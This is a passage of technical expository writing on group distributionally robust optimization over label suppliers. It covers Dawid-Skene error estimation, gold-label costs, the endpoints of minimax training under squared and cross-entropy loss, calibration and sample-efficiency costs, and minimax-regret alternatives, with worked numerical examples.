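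The same paper ran that check on records of police stops in New York, where the task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. The models did worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops. Training on those groups alone did not reduce the gaps, and *WILDS* suggests that their data are noisier, perhaps because of biased policing.

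Training on one group alone is a good test of whether the model was neglecting that group. If the loss stays high, the rest of the data was not the cause. The test can't distinguish inputs that lack the information from labels that are wrong, which is usually the distinction that matters when the group is a supervisor.

### Estimating error rates from overlap

When several supervisors label the same question, its difficulty is the same for all of them, and differences between their labels have to come from the supervisors. Dawid and Skene published the standard way to use this in 1979. For yes-or-no questions, their model gives each supervisor $k$ two rates. The sensitivity $\alpha_k$ is the probability of answering yes when yes is correct, and the specificity $\beta_k$ is the probability of answering no when no is correct. Nobody knows the correct answers, so the method estimates them together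 with the rates:

1. For each question, take the share of yes votes as a first guess at the probability that yes is correct.
2. Estimate each supervisor's two rates by comparing that supervisor's votes with the current guesses.
3. Update the probability for each question with Bayes' rule, so that votes from accurate supervisors count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Write $z_k = 1$ for a yes vote and $z_k = 0$ for a no vote, and let $\pi$ be the share of questions whose correct answer is yes. The probability in step 3 is

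$$\frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi) b}, \qquad a = \prod_k \alpha_k^{z_k}(1-\alpha_k)^{1-z_k}, \qquad b = \prod_k \beta_k^{1-z_k}(1-\beta_k)^{z_k}.$$

A small case makes it clear why agreement is enough. If two supervisors have error rates $e_i$ and $e_j$, equal on yes and no questions, and agree on a share $A_{ij}$ of the questions, then

$$2A_{ij} - 1 = (1 - 2e_i)(1 - 2e_j).$$

Three supervisors with error rates of 5%, 10% and 20% agree pairwise on 86%, 77% and 74% of questions. If each supervisor is right more often than wrong, the three agreement rates alone are enough to calculate the error rates. For the first supervisor, $(1 - 2e_1)^2 = 0.72 \times 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81$, so $e_1$ is 5%. The other two can be calculated in the same way.

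The products in $a$ and $b$ assume that supervisors' mistakes on a question are independent once the correct answer is fixed. Suppose instead that supervisors A and B share a habit that makes them both wrong on the same 20% of questions, yes and no alike, and that they are right on the rest. Supervisor C errs at random on 10%. A and B always agree with each other, and each agrees with C on 74% of questions. The method then estimates an error rate of 0% for A and B and 26% for C, even though C is the most accurate of the three. More labels from the same people wouldn't correct the mistake, because the wrong estimates fit the observed votes exactly.

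Hard questions can also violate the assumption. The model uses the same error rates for a supervisor on every question with the same correct answer, but in practice supervisors tend to make mistakes on the same confusing questions. Their errors then coincide more often than the model allows, and the estimated error rates are too low.

*Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) found that groups of annotators share labeling tendencies. On Wikipedia comments with about ten annotators each, native speakers of English marked 19.95% as personal attacks and non-native speakers marked 14.40%. The gaps for aggression and toxicity were in the same direction. An annotator's age had a significant effect on both sensitivity and specificity in all three datasets, and education had none. The paper used majority votes in place of correct answers, so a tendency shared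 by most annotators would not have counted as an error. The figures also don't establish that people in one group misjudge the same comments, which would violate independence, but borderline comments probably account for much of the gap. Fine-tuned copies of one language model would be a more extreme case of shared tendencies.

The Dawid-Skene method works well when the assumption holds. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, Beskorovainyi (2026) simulated twelve annotators voting on 1,500 yes-or-no items, with three, five or seven votes per item. Five annotators were experts with 85% to 97% accuracy, five were mediocre with 58% to 72%, and two were adversarial with 35% to 50%. Dawid-Skene recovered the correct labels six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote. It also beat a method that kept a running reliability score for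 each annotator by 3.9 to 7.0 points. Without the adversarial annotators, its lead over majority voting was 3.0 to 3.5 points.

With three votes per item, a classifier that reads product names in short runs of characters reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.973 when trained on Dawid-Skene labels, 0.956 on majority labels and 0.997 on correct labels. A simpler word-based model gained less than 0.01 from better labels. Beskorovainyi drew the votes independently and made every item equally hard, so the simulation doesn't show how well the method handles shared mistakes or difficult items.

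### Checking supervisors against gold labels

Gold labels, a small set of labels known to be correct, need no independence assumption. In the example with the shared habit, a gold set would reveal A and B's 20% error rate directly. The cost is in the numbers. To tell a supervisor with an error rate of 20% from one with 10%, each has to answer about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,(0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.9)}{(0.2 - 0.1)^2} \approx 196$$

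gold questions, so roughly 200. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% level, meaning that the test wrongly reports a difference between two equally good supervisors one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that it detects the real difference four times in five. With 40 gold questions each, it would detect the difference only about one time in four. Telling 20% from 15% takes about 900 each.

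Every supervisor can answer the same 200 gold questions, so the gold set need not grow with the crowd. But a hundred workers would have to supply 20,000 labels that add nothing new to the training data, and many crowd workers label fewer than 200 items in total.

The gold questions also need to cover the same range of difficulty for every supervisor. A specialist who errs on 20% of hard cases may well be better than a generalist who errs on 10% of easy ones. If each supervisor's gold questions came from the questions they already label, the error rates would still mix unreliable labeling with hard inputs. A fair comparison tests both supervisors on the hard cases, for which correct answers are usually expensive to obtain.

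### Erratic and steady losses

Inferring the cause of a high loss from the losses alone would take less work. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that this may be possible. Their method trains several models, most of which learn only from the highest-loss examples in each batch. The share of examples used varies by model but is never less than half. They argue that the losses of mislabeled examples vary erratically between passes over the data, whereas those of underrepresented examples stay high. If so, selecting high-loss examples would mostly pick up the underrepresented ones.

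Their evidence is indirect. They corrupted 10% or 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested how well the models recognized images from other datasets as unfamiliar. Selecting by loss beat selecting at random. They suggest the erratic losses as an explanation but plot no loss curves to support it. Their accuracy figures are less encouraging. Without added noise, the individual models were on average 1.1 points more accurate than ordinarily trained ones, but the lead fell to 0.7 points with 10% noise and 0.3 points with 20%, as one would expect if the selection increasingly picked up wrong labels.

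Studies that follow single examples mostly contradict the claim. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, tracked medical images during training. The model's predictions persistently disagreed with the given label for mislabeled images, but agreed some of the time for hard, correctly labeled ones. *Loss Knows Best* (2026) reports that wrongly annotated video frames keep a high loss through much of training, although some fluctuate early on, and notes that ambiguous frames can also have a high loss. In *CTRL* (2022), the average gap in loss between clean and wrong labels is clear for most of training. *Learning from Training Dynamics* (2022) partly supports the claim. It finds that the probability the model gives to a wrong label is lower on average and also varies more, especially in the second half of training, when the network may begin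 to memorize some wrong labels.

*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) uses another signal, how quickly a network forgets examples from one part of the data when it then trains on a second part. The network forgets mislabeled examples quickly, rare ones slowly, and examples from a harder kind of task not at all. The wrong labels in that experiment were random flips, so the result is weak evidence about a supervisor's systematic errors.

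Even if mislabeled examples had erratic losses, this would barely affect a supervisor's average loss, which is what group DRO responds to. Fluctuations that differ from one example to the next largely cancel in an average. If the loss on each example varied by about 0.5 from pass to pass, independently of the others, the average over 1,000 examples would vary by about 0.016. A careless supervisor's average loss is therefore steady and high, like that of a supervisor with hard questions. The selection method used by Wang and colleagues can skip a wrong label whenever its loss happens to be low, but a group weight applies to all of a supervisor's labels at once.

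The spread of losses within a group is more informative than their average. In the specialist case above, the careful supervisor's hard questions give a loss of 0.51 on correct labels and 0.92 on the few wrong ones. The careless supervisor's easy questions give 0.11 on the 80% of labels that are correct and 2.30 on the 20% that are wrong. The averages are nearly equal, but the careless supervisor's losses are spread about ten times as widely. To find unreliable labels, a designer could look for groups in which a minority of labels have a very high loss.

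Li and colleagues score each label by combining the model's uncertainty with whether its prediction matches the label, summed over training. To choose a cutoff, they assign some images to a made-up class, so that those labels must be wrong, and look at their scores. The share of a supervisor's labels that fall below the cutoff would roughly estimate that supervisor's error rate without gold labels. The estimate would miss any habitual errors that the student has learned, because the student's predictions would then match the wrong labels. It would also count the pharmacist's correct answers to the tricky questions as errors, because the student contradicts those labels most confidently.

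## What a student trained for the worst supervisor converges to

Collecting more labels does not lower a careless supervisor's loss floor. With unlimited labels and training, step sizes and chance would stop mattering, but the floors would still differ, and those differences determine where the student ends up. For squared loss, which suits numeric labels, the exact endpoint follows from simple algebra. The derivation for cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no questions, requires one more idea.

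### Squared loss with two supervisors

Suppose that all supervisors label the same kind of inputs. Supervisor $k$'s label for input $x$ is $f_k(x)$ plus random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma_k^2$. The function $f_k$ contains everything regular about the labels, including the supervisor's systematic errors. A student that predicts $f(x)$ then has the average loss

$$L_k(f) = \overline{(f(x) - f_k(x))^2} + \sigma_k^2,$$

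where the bar is an average over inputs. The first part is the squared distance between student and supervisor, and training can shrink it. The second part is the loss floor. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, split the loss in the same way for linear regression. Their $\sigma_k^2$ covers more than noise, because it also includes any pattern in the labels that a linear model can't follow, as in the case of the grandmaster's chess moves.

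Take two supervisors, A and B. Let $D^2$ be the squared distance between $f_A$ and $f_B$, and let $\Delta = \sigma_A^2 - \sigma_B^2$ be the amount by which A is noisier. The best student lies on the straight line between the two, since moving any other student to the nearest point on that line brings it closer to both. Write it as $f = w f_A + (1-w) f_B$, where $w$ is the weight on A. Its losses are

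$$L_A = (1-w)^2 D^2 + \sigma_A^2, \qquad L_B = w^2 D^2 + \sigma_B^2.$$

As $w$ grows, $L_A$ falls and $L_B$ rises, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. Setting them equal gives

$$w = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\Delta}{2D^2}.$$

If this value is above 1, the losses are never equal and the student copies A. When the supervisors are equally noisy, the student is halfway between them, and any extra noise in one moves the student toward that supervisor. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) reports the same two results for data from several sources.

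Suppose two workers rate how offensive comments are, and we record each rating as its difference from the correct one, so the correct value is 0. Worker A rates 0.4 too high on average, with a variance of 0.09. Worker B is right on average, with a variance of 0.01. Then $D^2 = 0.16$ and $\Delta = 0.08$, so $w = 0.75$ and the student converges to 0.30. Its loss is $0.1^2 + 0.09 = 0.10$ on A's ratings and $0.3^2 + 0.01 = 0.10$ on B's. Pooled training on equal numbers of ratings from each worker would converge to 0.20.

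The next table changes only the variance of A's ratings and leaves A's bias at 0.4.

| Variance of A's ratings | Weight on A | Student's rating | Worst loss on the workers' ratings | Squared error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.073 | 0.063 |
| 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.133 | 0.123 |
| 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.170 | 0.160 |

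The extra variance contains no information about the correct rating, and it would not change the predictions of a student trained on A's labels alone. It matters only because group DRO compares A's loss with B's. Once A's variance reaches 0.17, B's ratings have no influence on the student. Mo and colleagues give the condition for any number of supervisors: the student copies supervisor $k$ once $\sigma_k^2$ is at least as large as the loss a copy of $k$ would have on each other supervisor's labels.

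The number of supervisors who agree with B makes no difference either. Eight more workers exactly like B would leave the student at 0.30, because they add eight copies of a loss that is already in the comparison. Pooled training with equal numbers of ratings from all ten workers would end at 0.04. Group DRO can protect a lone pharmacist because it ignores the majority, but it also ignores the majority when the majority is right.

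The better supervisor can also be the noisier one. If B had a noise variance of 0.09 and A had 0.01, the student would end at 0.10, closer to the truth than the pooled student's 0.20. Group DRO would help in this way if the noisier supervisor were a hasty but unbiased expert. To count on this, the designer would need some outside reason to think that the noisier supervisor is less biased.

The student is more sensitive to noise when the supervisors disagree less. If A rated comments only 0.2 too high, $D^2$ would be 0.04, and the same noise difference of 0.08 would be enough for the student to copy A completely. Copying A would then cause a smaller error, though, because the two supervisors nearly agree.

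### Cross-entropy and the hardest mixture

A second derivation gives the same endpoint and carries over to other losses. With the group weights $q$ fixed, training amounts to training on labels from a mixture of supervisors, where each label comes from supervisor $k$ with probability $q_k$. For squared loss, the student with the lowest loss on that mixture predicts the average of the $f_k$ weighted by $q$. For cross-entropy, it predicts the average of the supervisors' answer probabilities with the same weights. Its loss measures how hard the mixture's labels are to predict. Group DRO chooses the student first and then the worst weights for that student. If the order can be reversed, the problem becomes finding the mixture that is hardest to predict, then training on it in the ordinary way.

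For squared loss, the difficulty of a mixture is its variance around the average prediction, which for A and B is

$$w\sigma_A^2 + (1-w)\sigma_B^2 + w(1-w)D^2.$$

This peaks at exactly the $w$ found above, and at $w = 0.75$ it equals 0.10, the worst loss in the table's middle row.

For cross-entropy, the difficulty of a mixture is its entropy. If a supervisor answers yes with probability $p$, the entropy of the answers is

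$$H(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is zero when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.693 at $p = 0.5$. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, treat the problem as a game. One player picks a prediction, the other picks a distribution from a set, and the first player pays the log loss. They show that the order of play doesn't matter if the set is closed and convex, meaning that it contains its own limits and all mixtures of its members. The first player's best prediction is then the distribution in the set with the highest entropy. Nothing in the rules restricts the first player to predictions from the set, so it is a consequence of the game that the best one lies there.

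Labels also depend on inputs, so the relevant quantity for a student is conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the label once the input is known. *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (2016) states the principle in that form. Thudi and Maddison (2024) prove it for group DRO in *MixMax*, assuming the student can be any bounded function and the loss is convex in its predictions. The result can fail for a network of limited size, as in Sagawa and colleagues' two-point example, where no fixed weighting reached group DRO's solution.

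Suppose that, on a single question, one supervisor answers yes 90% of the time and another 60%. Mixtures of the two answer yes between 60% and 90% of the time, and the most uncertain mixture is the one at 60%. Under this principle, the group DRO student gives yes a probability of 0.6, regardless of the more confident supervisor. Its loss is 0.673 on the 60% supervisor's labels and 0.551 on the 90% supervisor's. A pooled student would give yes a probability of 0.75 and have losses of 0.727 and 0.398, so its worst loss is higher.

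Now suppose the supervisors answer yes 90% and 30% of the time. The mixtures run from 30% to 90%, which includes 50%, so the student predicts 0.5 even though neither supervisor is undecided. This prediction puts a third of the weight on the first supervisor and two thirds on the second, and its loss is 0.693 on both. Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning*, note that the worst-case solution can lie strictly inside the set of mixtures and match none of the original sources.

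*A Unifying View of Distributionally Robust Optimization for Probability Smoothing* (2026) proves the matching result for problems without inputs. The solution is the unique highest-entropy distribution in the set, and the worst-case loss equals that entropy. A designer could use this to test the supervisors. If the student's final worst-group loss is close to 0.693 on yes-or-no questions, some mixture of the supervisors gives labels almost as unpredictable as coin flips.

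With many questions, the student can't choose a new mixture for each one, because a single set of weights applies to the whole dataset. It converges to the mixture with the highest average uncertainty. Thudi and Maddison simulated two sources whose yes-probabilities were mirror images across all inputs, and their method produced random guessing on every input. When they shifted one curve slightly, so that no mixture was an even split everywhere, the method found a mixture closer to random guessing than either source.

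A worker who clicks at random is the extreme case, because answers that are yes half the time on every question have the highest entropy that yes-or-no labels can have. Whatever the other supervisors do, the only student that minimizes the worst loss gives 0.5 to every question. With unlimited training, one random clicker among a hundred careful supervisors would therefore leave a student that has learned nothing. Real training usually stops earlier, when the weights on supervisors may not have fully shifted to the random clicker.

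### Supervisors who label different questions

The outcome depends heavily on whether the supervisors label the same questions. When they don't, the student's prediction for a question is still a weighted average of the supervisors' predictions, but in Thudi and Maddison's formula each supervisor's weight is proportional to its group weight times how often it labels questions of that kind. If only one supervisor labels a certain kind of question, the student copies that supervisor there regardless of the group weights.

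Group DRO therefore doesn't change what a student learns from two specialists with no questions in common, given unlimited labels and a student flexible enough to treat the two kinds of question separately. The weights still shift, perhaps entirely to the noisier specialist, but this doesn't affect the result. The weights do affect a smaller student, which has to share its capacity between the two kinds of question.

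Group DRO is most likely to help when supervisors partly overlap in the questions they label. Suppose a pharmacist supplies 2% of all labels, all of them on drug questions, and generalists supply the rest, 5% of them on drug questions. In pooled training, the pharmacist has $0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.05)$, or about 29%, of the influence on drug questions. If the generalists are treated as one group and given the same weight as the pharmacist, the pharmacist's share rises to 95%, and the generalists keep full control of everything else. Even a small increase in the pharmacist's weight gives them most of the influence in the one area where they know more.

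Thudi and Maddison's method, MixMax, makes the target easier to reach. It trains a separate model on each source, searches for the weights that make the mixture hardest to predict, and then either averages the models or trains a new one on the mixture. Thudi and Maddison tested it on three artificial sources of short token sequences. The averaged models had a lower worst-source loss than a model trained with the usual group DRO algorithm, and the gap grew as the sources became less alike. The mixture weights from group DRO were only about as good as equal weights.

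The usual algorithm may stop well short of the hardest mixture of supervisors. A better optimizer would get closer, but if that mixture consists mostly of one careless supervisor's labels, it would also move the student further toward those labels.

### Random error without systematic error

Suppose every question has one correct answer and supervisor $k$ flips a share $\varepsilon_k$ of labels at random, so it gives the correct answer with probability $1 - \varepsilon_k$. If all the flip rates are below one half, every mixture of supervisors gives the correct answer a probability above one half, and the most uncertain mixture puts all its weight on the noisiest supervisor. The student therefore gives the correct answer a probability of $1 - \varepsilon_{\max}$, where $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the highest flip rate.

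With flip rates of 10% and 40%, the student gives 0.6 to the correct answer of every question. Its yes-or-no decisions are all correct, just as they would be with clean labels, so with unlimited data random error alone doesn't hurt accuracy. The same holds when the correct answer is itself uncertain. If the true probability of yes is $\eta(x)$, flipping labels at rate $\varepsilon$ changes it to

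$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\left(\eta(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

which is closer to one half but on the same side of it. The student's class has to contain these flattened probabilities as well as the true ones. A simple logistic model may contain $\eta$ and not its flattened version, and then the noise can move the decision boundary too.

The result breaks down when a supervisor's flip rate exceeds one half. If one of two supervisors is a worker who misread the instructions and gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, while the other errs 10% of the time, mixtures of the two give the correct answer between 40% and 90% of the time. The student puts 80% of the weight on the confused worker and assigns probability 0.5 to the correct answer, which is no better than guessing.

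Even when its decisions are right, the student is underconfident. It assigns a probability of 0.6 where the careful supervisor's labels are right 90% of the time. A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 0.6 happen 60% of the time. Verma and colleagues show that the worst-case student is calibrated for the hardest mixture but generally not for any other source. They also bound the calibration error for each source by the difference between the hardest mixture's entropy and the source's own. For the careful supervisor, the bound is $0.673 - 0.325 = 0.348$, and the actual error, in the same units, is 0.226.

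Underconfidence can change real decisions. Suppose a clinic treats patients on the student's advice, and treating a healthy patient is four times as bad as missing a sick one. The clinic should then treat only when the probability of illness is above 0.8. A student whose predictions never exceed 0.6 would never recommend treatment, even though it identifies every sick patient correctly. Verma and colleagues describe a similar setting, in which several hospitals train one predictor together. They warn that the same prediction can mean different things at different hospitals, and that the worst-case guarantee covers only decision costs consistent with the training loss.

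If the designer knows the noisiest supervisor's flip rate $\varepsilon$, they can easily restore the student's confidence by subtracting $\varepsilon$ from its probability and dividing by $1 - 2\varepsilon$. At 40% flips, this turns 0.6 into $(0.6 - 0.4)/0.2 = 1$. But dividing by 0.2 also multiplies any estimation error in the student's probabilities by five, which becomes serious when labels are limited.

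### The cost with a limited number of labels

Noisy labels contain less information, so a student that relies on them needs more of them. Suppose that some clue in the input raises the chance of a yes from 50% to $50\% + \delta$, where $\delta$ is small. Flipping labels at rate $\varepsilon$ shrinks the rise to $(1 - 2\varepsilon)\delta$, while the chance variation in the share of yes labels stays about the same. The number of labels needed to detect the clue therefore grows in proportion to

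$$\frac{1}{(1 - 2\varepsilon)^2}.$$

The clue keeps 80% of its size when a supervisor flips 10% of labels, and 20% when a supervisor flips 40%. It is four times smaller with the second supervisor, so finding it takes sixteen times as many labels. The gap is larger for repeated votes on a single question with a definite answer, where a majority vote needs about 25 times as many votes to reach the same very low error rate.

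Suppose each of these supervisors supplies 1,000 labels. The careful supervisor's labels are equivalent to $1{,}000 \times 0.64 = 640$ clean ones, and the careless supervisor's are equivalent to $1{,}000 \times 0.04 = 40$. If group DRO moves all the weight to the careless supervisor, the student learns from the equivalent of 40 clean labels. Pooled training gives the equivalent of 500, because the average clue size is 50% and $0.5^2 \times 2{,}000 = 500$. The best possible weighting would give 680. With unlimited labels, students trained in all three ways would make the same decisions.

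By the same rough measure, the student in Piratla and colleagues' toy experiment had 450 labels equivalent to about 160 clean ones, while pooled training on the whole dataset would have given it the equivalent of about 670. The rule it had to learn was simple, so even 160 might have been enough for a decent classifier. A large network learning a subtle task would probably lose much more accuracy.

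Formal results on how error shrinks with sample size are more reassuring. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies logistic models trained for the worst case over several sources. It fixes the inputs to those of a target population and mixes only the sources' labeling behavior, which is the same as ordinary group DRO when all sources have the same inputs. The paper first proves that the distance between the estimated and ideal parameters shrinks at a rate of $(d/n)^{1/4}$, where $d$ is the number of input features and $n$ is the size of the smallest source. A finer analysis improves this to $\sqrt{d/n}$, the usual rate for ordinary training.

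So taking the maximum over supervisors doesn't slow learning in the long run. But $n$ is the number of labels from the supervisor with the fewest, and a supervisor with 100 labels gives a bound ten times as large as one with 10,000. A 40% flip rate would also make the bound larger by increasing the constants in front of the rate.

Guo and colleagues find that the estimate is not always normally distributed, even with a lot of data, so standard confidence intervals can be wrong. This can happen when supervisors label very similarly, as in a crowd of similar workers, because the weights become unstable. It can also happen when one supervisor, such as a single careless worker, takes a dominating weight and pushes the weights against the boundary at 0 or 1. Guo and colleagues compute a different kind of interval by repeatedly perturbing the problem, and prove that it remains valid in both cases.

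### Systematic error moves the answer

Random flips don't change the student's decisions, because every supervisor still favors the correct answer. Systematic errors can change them. Suppose that one supervisor slips at random on 5% of questions, and that a second has the same slip rate but habitually gives the wrong answer to the longest fifth of questions. Both are right on 95% of the short questions. On the long ones, the first is right 95% of the time, and the second is right only when it slips, 5% of the time. The hardest mixture weights the two supervisors equally, so the student gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 on short questions and 0.5 on long ones. Pooled training with equal numbers of labels from each supervisor gives the same result.

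If the second supervisor slips at random on 20% of questions instead of 5%, it is right on 80% of the short questions and 20% of the long ones, where it is right only when a slip reverses its habitual wrong answer. The hardest mixture puts about 95% of the weight on this supervisor. The group DRO student then gives the correct answer a probability of 0.81 on short questions and 0.24 on long ones, so it gets the long questions wrong. A student trained on equal numbers of labels pooled from both supervisors would give 0.875 and 0.575 and answer both kinds correctly.

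The student learns the supervisor's habit because that supervisor also makes more random errors, which raise its loss and lead group DRO to give it more weight. Extra random error without the habit would only have lowered the student's confidence, and the habit with equal noise would have left the student undecided on the long questions. Real supervisors usually make both kinds of mistake, so this is likely to be the typical way that group DRO over supervisors produces wrong answers.

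### What the worst-case guarantee covers

Group DRO does guarantee that the student's average loss on labels from any mixture of the supervisors is no higher than its loss on the worst-fitted one. In the rating example, this bound is 0.10, whether future ratings come from A, B, or both in any proportion. The pooled student at 0.20 has a loss of 0.13 on A's ratings and 0.05 on B's, so group DRO gives better protection to someone who doesn't know who will give the ratings. Verma and colleagues show that the hardest mixture sets a lower limit on the worst-case loss of any single predictor.

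The guarantee limits the student's error against the supervisors' labels, and it covers error against the truth only if the truth is one of the mixtures. In the rating example it is, because B is right on average. The guarantee is still weak, since it only limits the squared error against the truth to $0.10 - 0.01 = 0.09$. The student's error is 0.09, while the pooled student's is 0.04. If B also rated comments too high, say by 0.2, every mixture would lie between 0.2 and 0.4, and no choice of weights could bring the student's error to 0.

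Group DRO isn't the cautious choice even for a designer who knows that one of the two workers is right on average but not which one. At 0.30, the student is 0.30 from the truth if B is right and 0.10 from it if A is right. At 0.20, it would be 0.20 away in either case. Training on excess risk instead of loss ends at 0.20, the midpoint between the two workers' averages. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether worst-case reasoning is a good basis for decisions, and they note that all minimax approaches have problems.

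Group DRO is therefore better suited to tasks where the goal is to predict the labels themselves. For example, an app might predict the rating each customer will give, and the correct answer is whatever rating the customer gives. When the correct answer doesn't depend on the supervisors, as with whether two drugs interact, a low loss on every supervisor's labels helps only to the extent that the supervisors are right.

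In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) present an efficient algorithm for group DRO with arbitrary label noise. It trains a single artificial neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function such as ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero). The algorithm uses squared error and knows which group each example comes from. The problem is hard even for one neuron because the loss is not convex in the weights. The researchers note that for a single group with arbitrary noise, no polynomial-time algorithm can be guaranteed to match the best neuron exactly.

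Let $w_*$ be the neuron that minimizes the worst-group loss, and let $\text{OPT}_m$ be its loss on its worst group. If the inputs are well behaved and each group supplies enough samples, the algorithm returns a neuron $\hat{w}$ with

$$\|\hat{w} - w_*\|^2 \le C \cdot \text{OPT}_m + \epsilon,$$

where $C$ is a constant greater than 1 and $\epsilon$ shrinks as the number of samples grows. They also bound the returned neuron's loss on the worst-case mixture for $w_*$ by a constant times $\text{OPT}_m$, plus a term proportional to $\epsilon$. The number of samples grows in proportion to the number of groups, which matches the best known rate for easier, convex versions of the problem up to logarithmic factors.

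The theorem is an advance on the optimization side, because earlier guarantees for group DRO mostly needed convex losses. Robustness to label noise in this sense means that bad labels can't move the algorithm far from $w_*$. But $w_*$ is the solution that fits the given labels in the worst-group sense, so it can be far from the truth. In the rating example, the counterpart of $w_*$ is the student at 0.30, which is three quarters of the way to copying A.

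$\text{OPT}_m$ is also measured on the given labels, so it includes their noise. More data shrinks $\epsilon$ but not $\text{OPT}_m$, which is at least the variance of the noisiest supervisor's labels. As a rough illustration, $\text{OPT}_m$ is 0.10 in the rating example, so even with a constant barely above 1, the returned student could be about 0.32 away from 0.30 in either direction. That range includes the truth at 0, a copy of A at 0.40, and ratings higher than either worker's average. The bound becomes informative when a single neuron fits every supervisor's labels closely, which is also when the choice between group DRO and pooled training matters least.

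## Comparing each supervisor with its own loss floor

In the rating example, worker A's extra noise pulled the group DRO student from 0.20 to 0.30, because group DRO compares losses that have different floors. The direct repair is to subtract each supervisor's floor before taking the maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_k \; \left\{ L_k(\theta) - L_k^* \right\}.$$

The difference in braces is the student's excess risk on supervisor $k$. Subtracting the floors would not affect pooled training, because it lowers the average loss by a constant. It changes the result here because the maximum depends on how the supervisors' losses compare.

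Statisticians have used this criterion, minimax regret, since Leonard Savage's 1951 work on decision theory. Agarwal and Zhang applied it to worst-case training in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, which gives an example where it helps and another where it does harm.

### Where subtracting the floor helps and where it hurts

The favorable example has two sources of numbers. One always gives 0.1. The other gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its average is 0.5 and its variance is 0.25. The student may answer only 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error.

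| Student's answer | Loss, steady source | Loss, noisy source | Excess risk, steady source | Excess risk, noisy source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

The worst loss is 0.29 at an answer of 0.3 and 0.26 at 0.6, so group DRO chooses 0.6, which is higher than the average of either source. The worst excess risk is 0.03 at 0.3 and 0.21 at 0.6, so the excess-risk objective chooses 0.3, halfway between the two averages. Restricting the student to two answers exaggerates the problem a little. If the student could give any answer, group DRO would choose 0.5, copying the noisy source, and the excess-risk objective would still choose 0.3.

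In the unfavorable example, the student chooses among three models with the following losses on two groups. The 0.51 stands for any number slightly above 0.5.

| Model | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Worst loss | Worst excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The floors are 0 and 0.4. Group DRO picks the third model. The excess-risk objective picks the second, whose loss is 0.01 lower on group 1 but 0.5 higher on group 2. Agarwal and Zhang consider the third model arguably the right choice. They say that such cases can arise in practice when the best models for different groups vary greatly, possibly because of overfitting.

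The repair depends on accurate estimates of the floors, which overfitting can distort. The floor of group 1 comes from a single model with zero loss. Suppose that model had memorized the group's labels and would have a loss of 0.3 on fresh ones. With a floor of 0.3, the second model's worst excess risk would still be 0.5, but the third model's would be only 0.21, and both objectives would choose the third.

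### Training with one extra model per supervisor

Mo and colleagues give a procedure that follows the formula closely:

1. Train a separate model on each supervisor's labels and record its lowest loss as that supervisor's floor.
2. Compute the student's loss on each supervisor's labels and subtract the floor.
3. Choose group weights from the excess risks and the directions in which each group would move the student.
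4. Update the student with the weighted sum of the groups' gradients, and return to step 2.

For smooth, strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with a minimum amount of curvature everywhere), they prove that the squared distance to the solution shrinks by a constant factor each round.

Step 3 could also use group DRO's multiplicative update, with the excess risk in place of the loss. In the earlier worked example, the careless supervisor flips 20% of the labels and the careful one flips 5%. If the student gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8, it matches the careless supervisor's own model, so the difference in loss is zero on each of that supervisor's labels, flipped or not. The careful supervisor's own model gives 0.95, so the student's excess risk on that supervisor's labels is about 0.094. After 1,000 updates at a step size of 0.01, the careful supervisor would have 72% of the weight,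 whereas group DRO gave the careless one 89%. If the student can keep learning, its probability for the correct answer settles at about 0.88.

Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm has to solve a complete training problem in every round, which becomes very slow with a large dataset. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) replaces this with small updates. One version trains a model for each group, estimates its loss on new examples, and then runs the usual group DRO updates on the student's loss minus that estimate. This needs three sets of examples from each group and produces no usable student until the last stage.

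Their other version trains the supervisors' models and the student at the same time. In each round, the algorithm draws one label from every supervisor and uses it to update that supervisor's own model. On the same label, it compares the student's loss with the loss of an average of the supervisor's earlier models. It uses this difference to update the group weights, then takes a weighted step on the student. The differences are inaccurate at first because the supervisors' models are still poor. Zhang and colleagues prove, for convex losses, that these inaccuracies shrink quickly enough that the remaining error after $t$ rounds is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$, which is close to the best possible rate.

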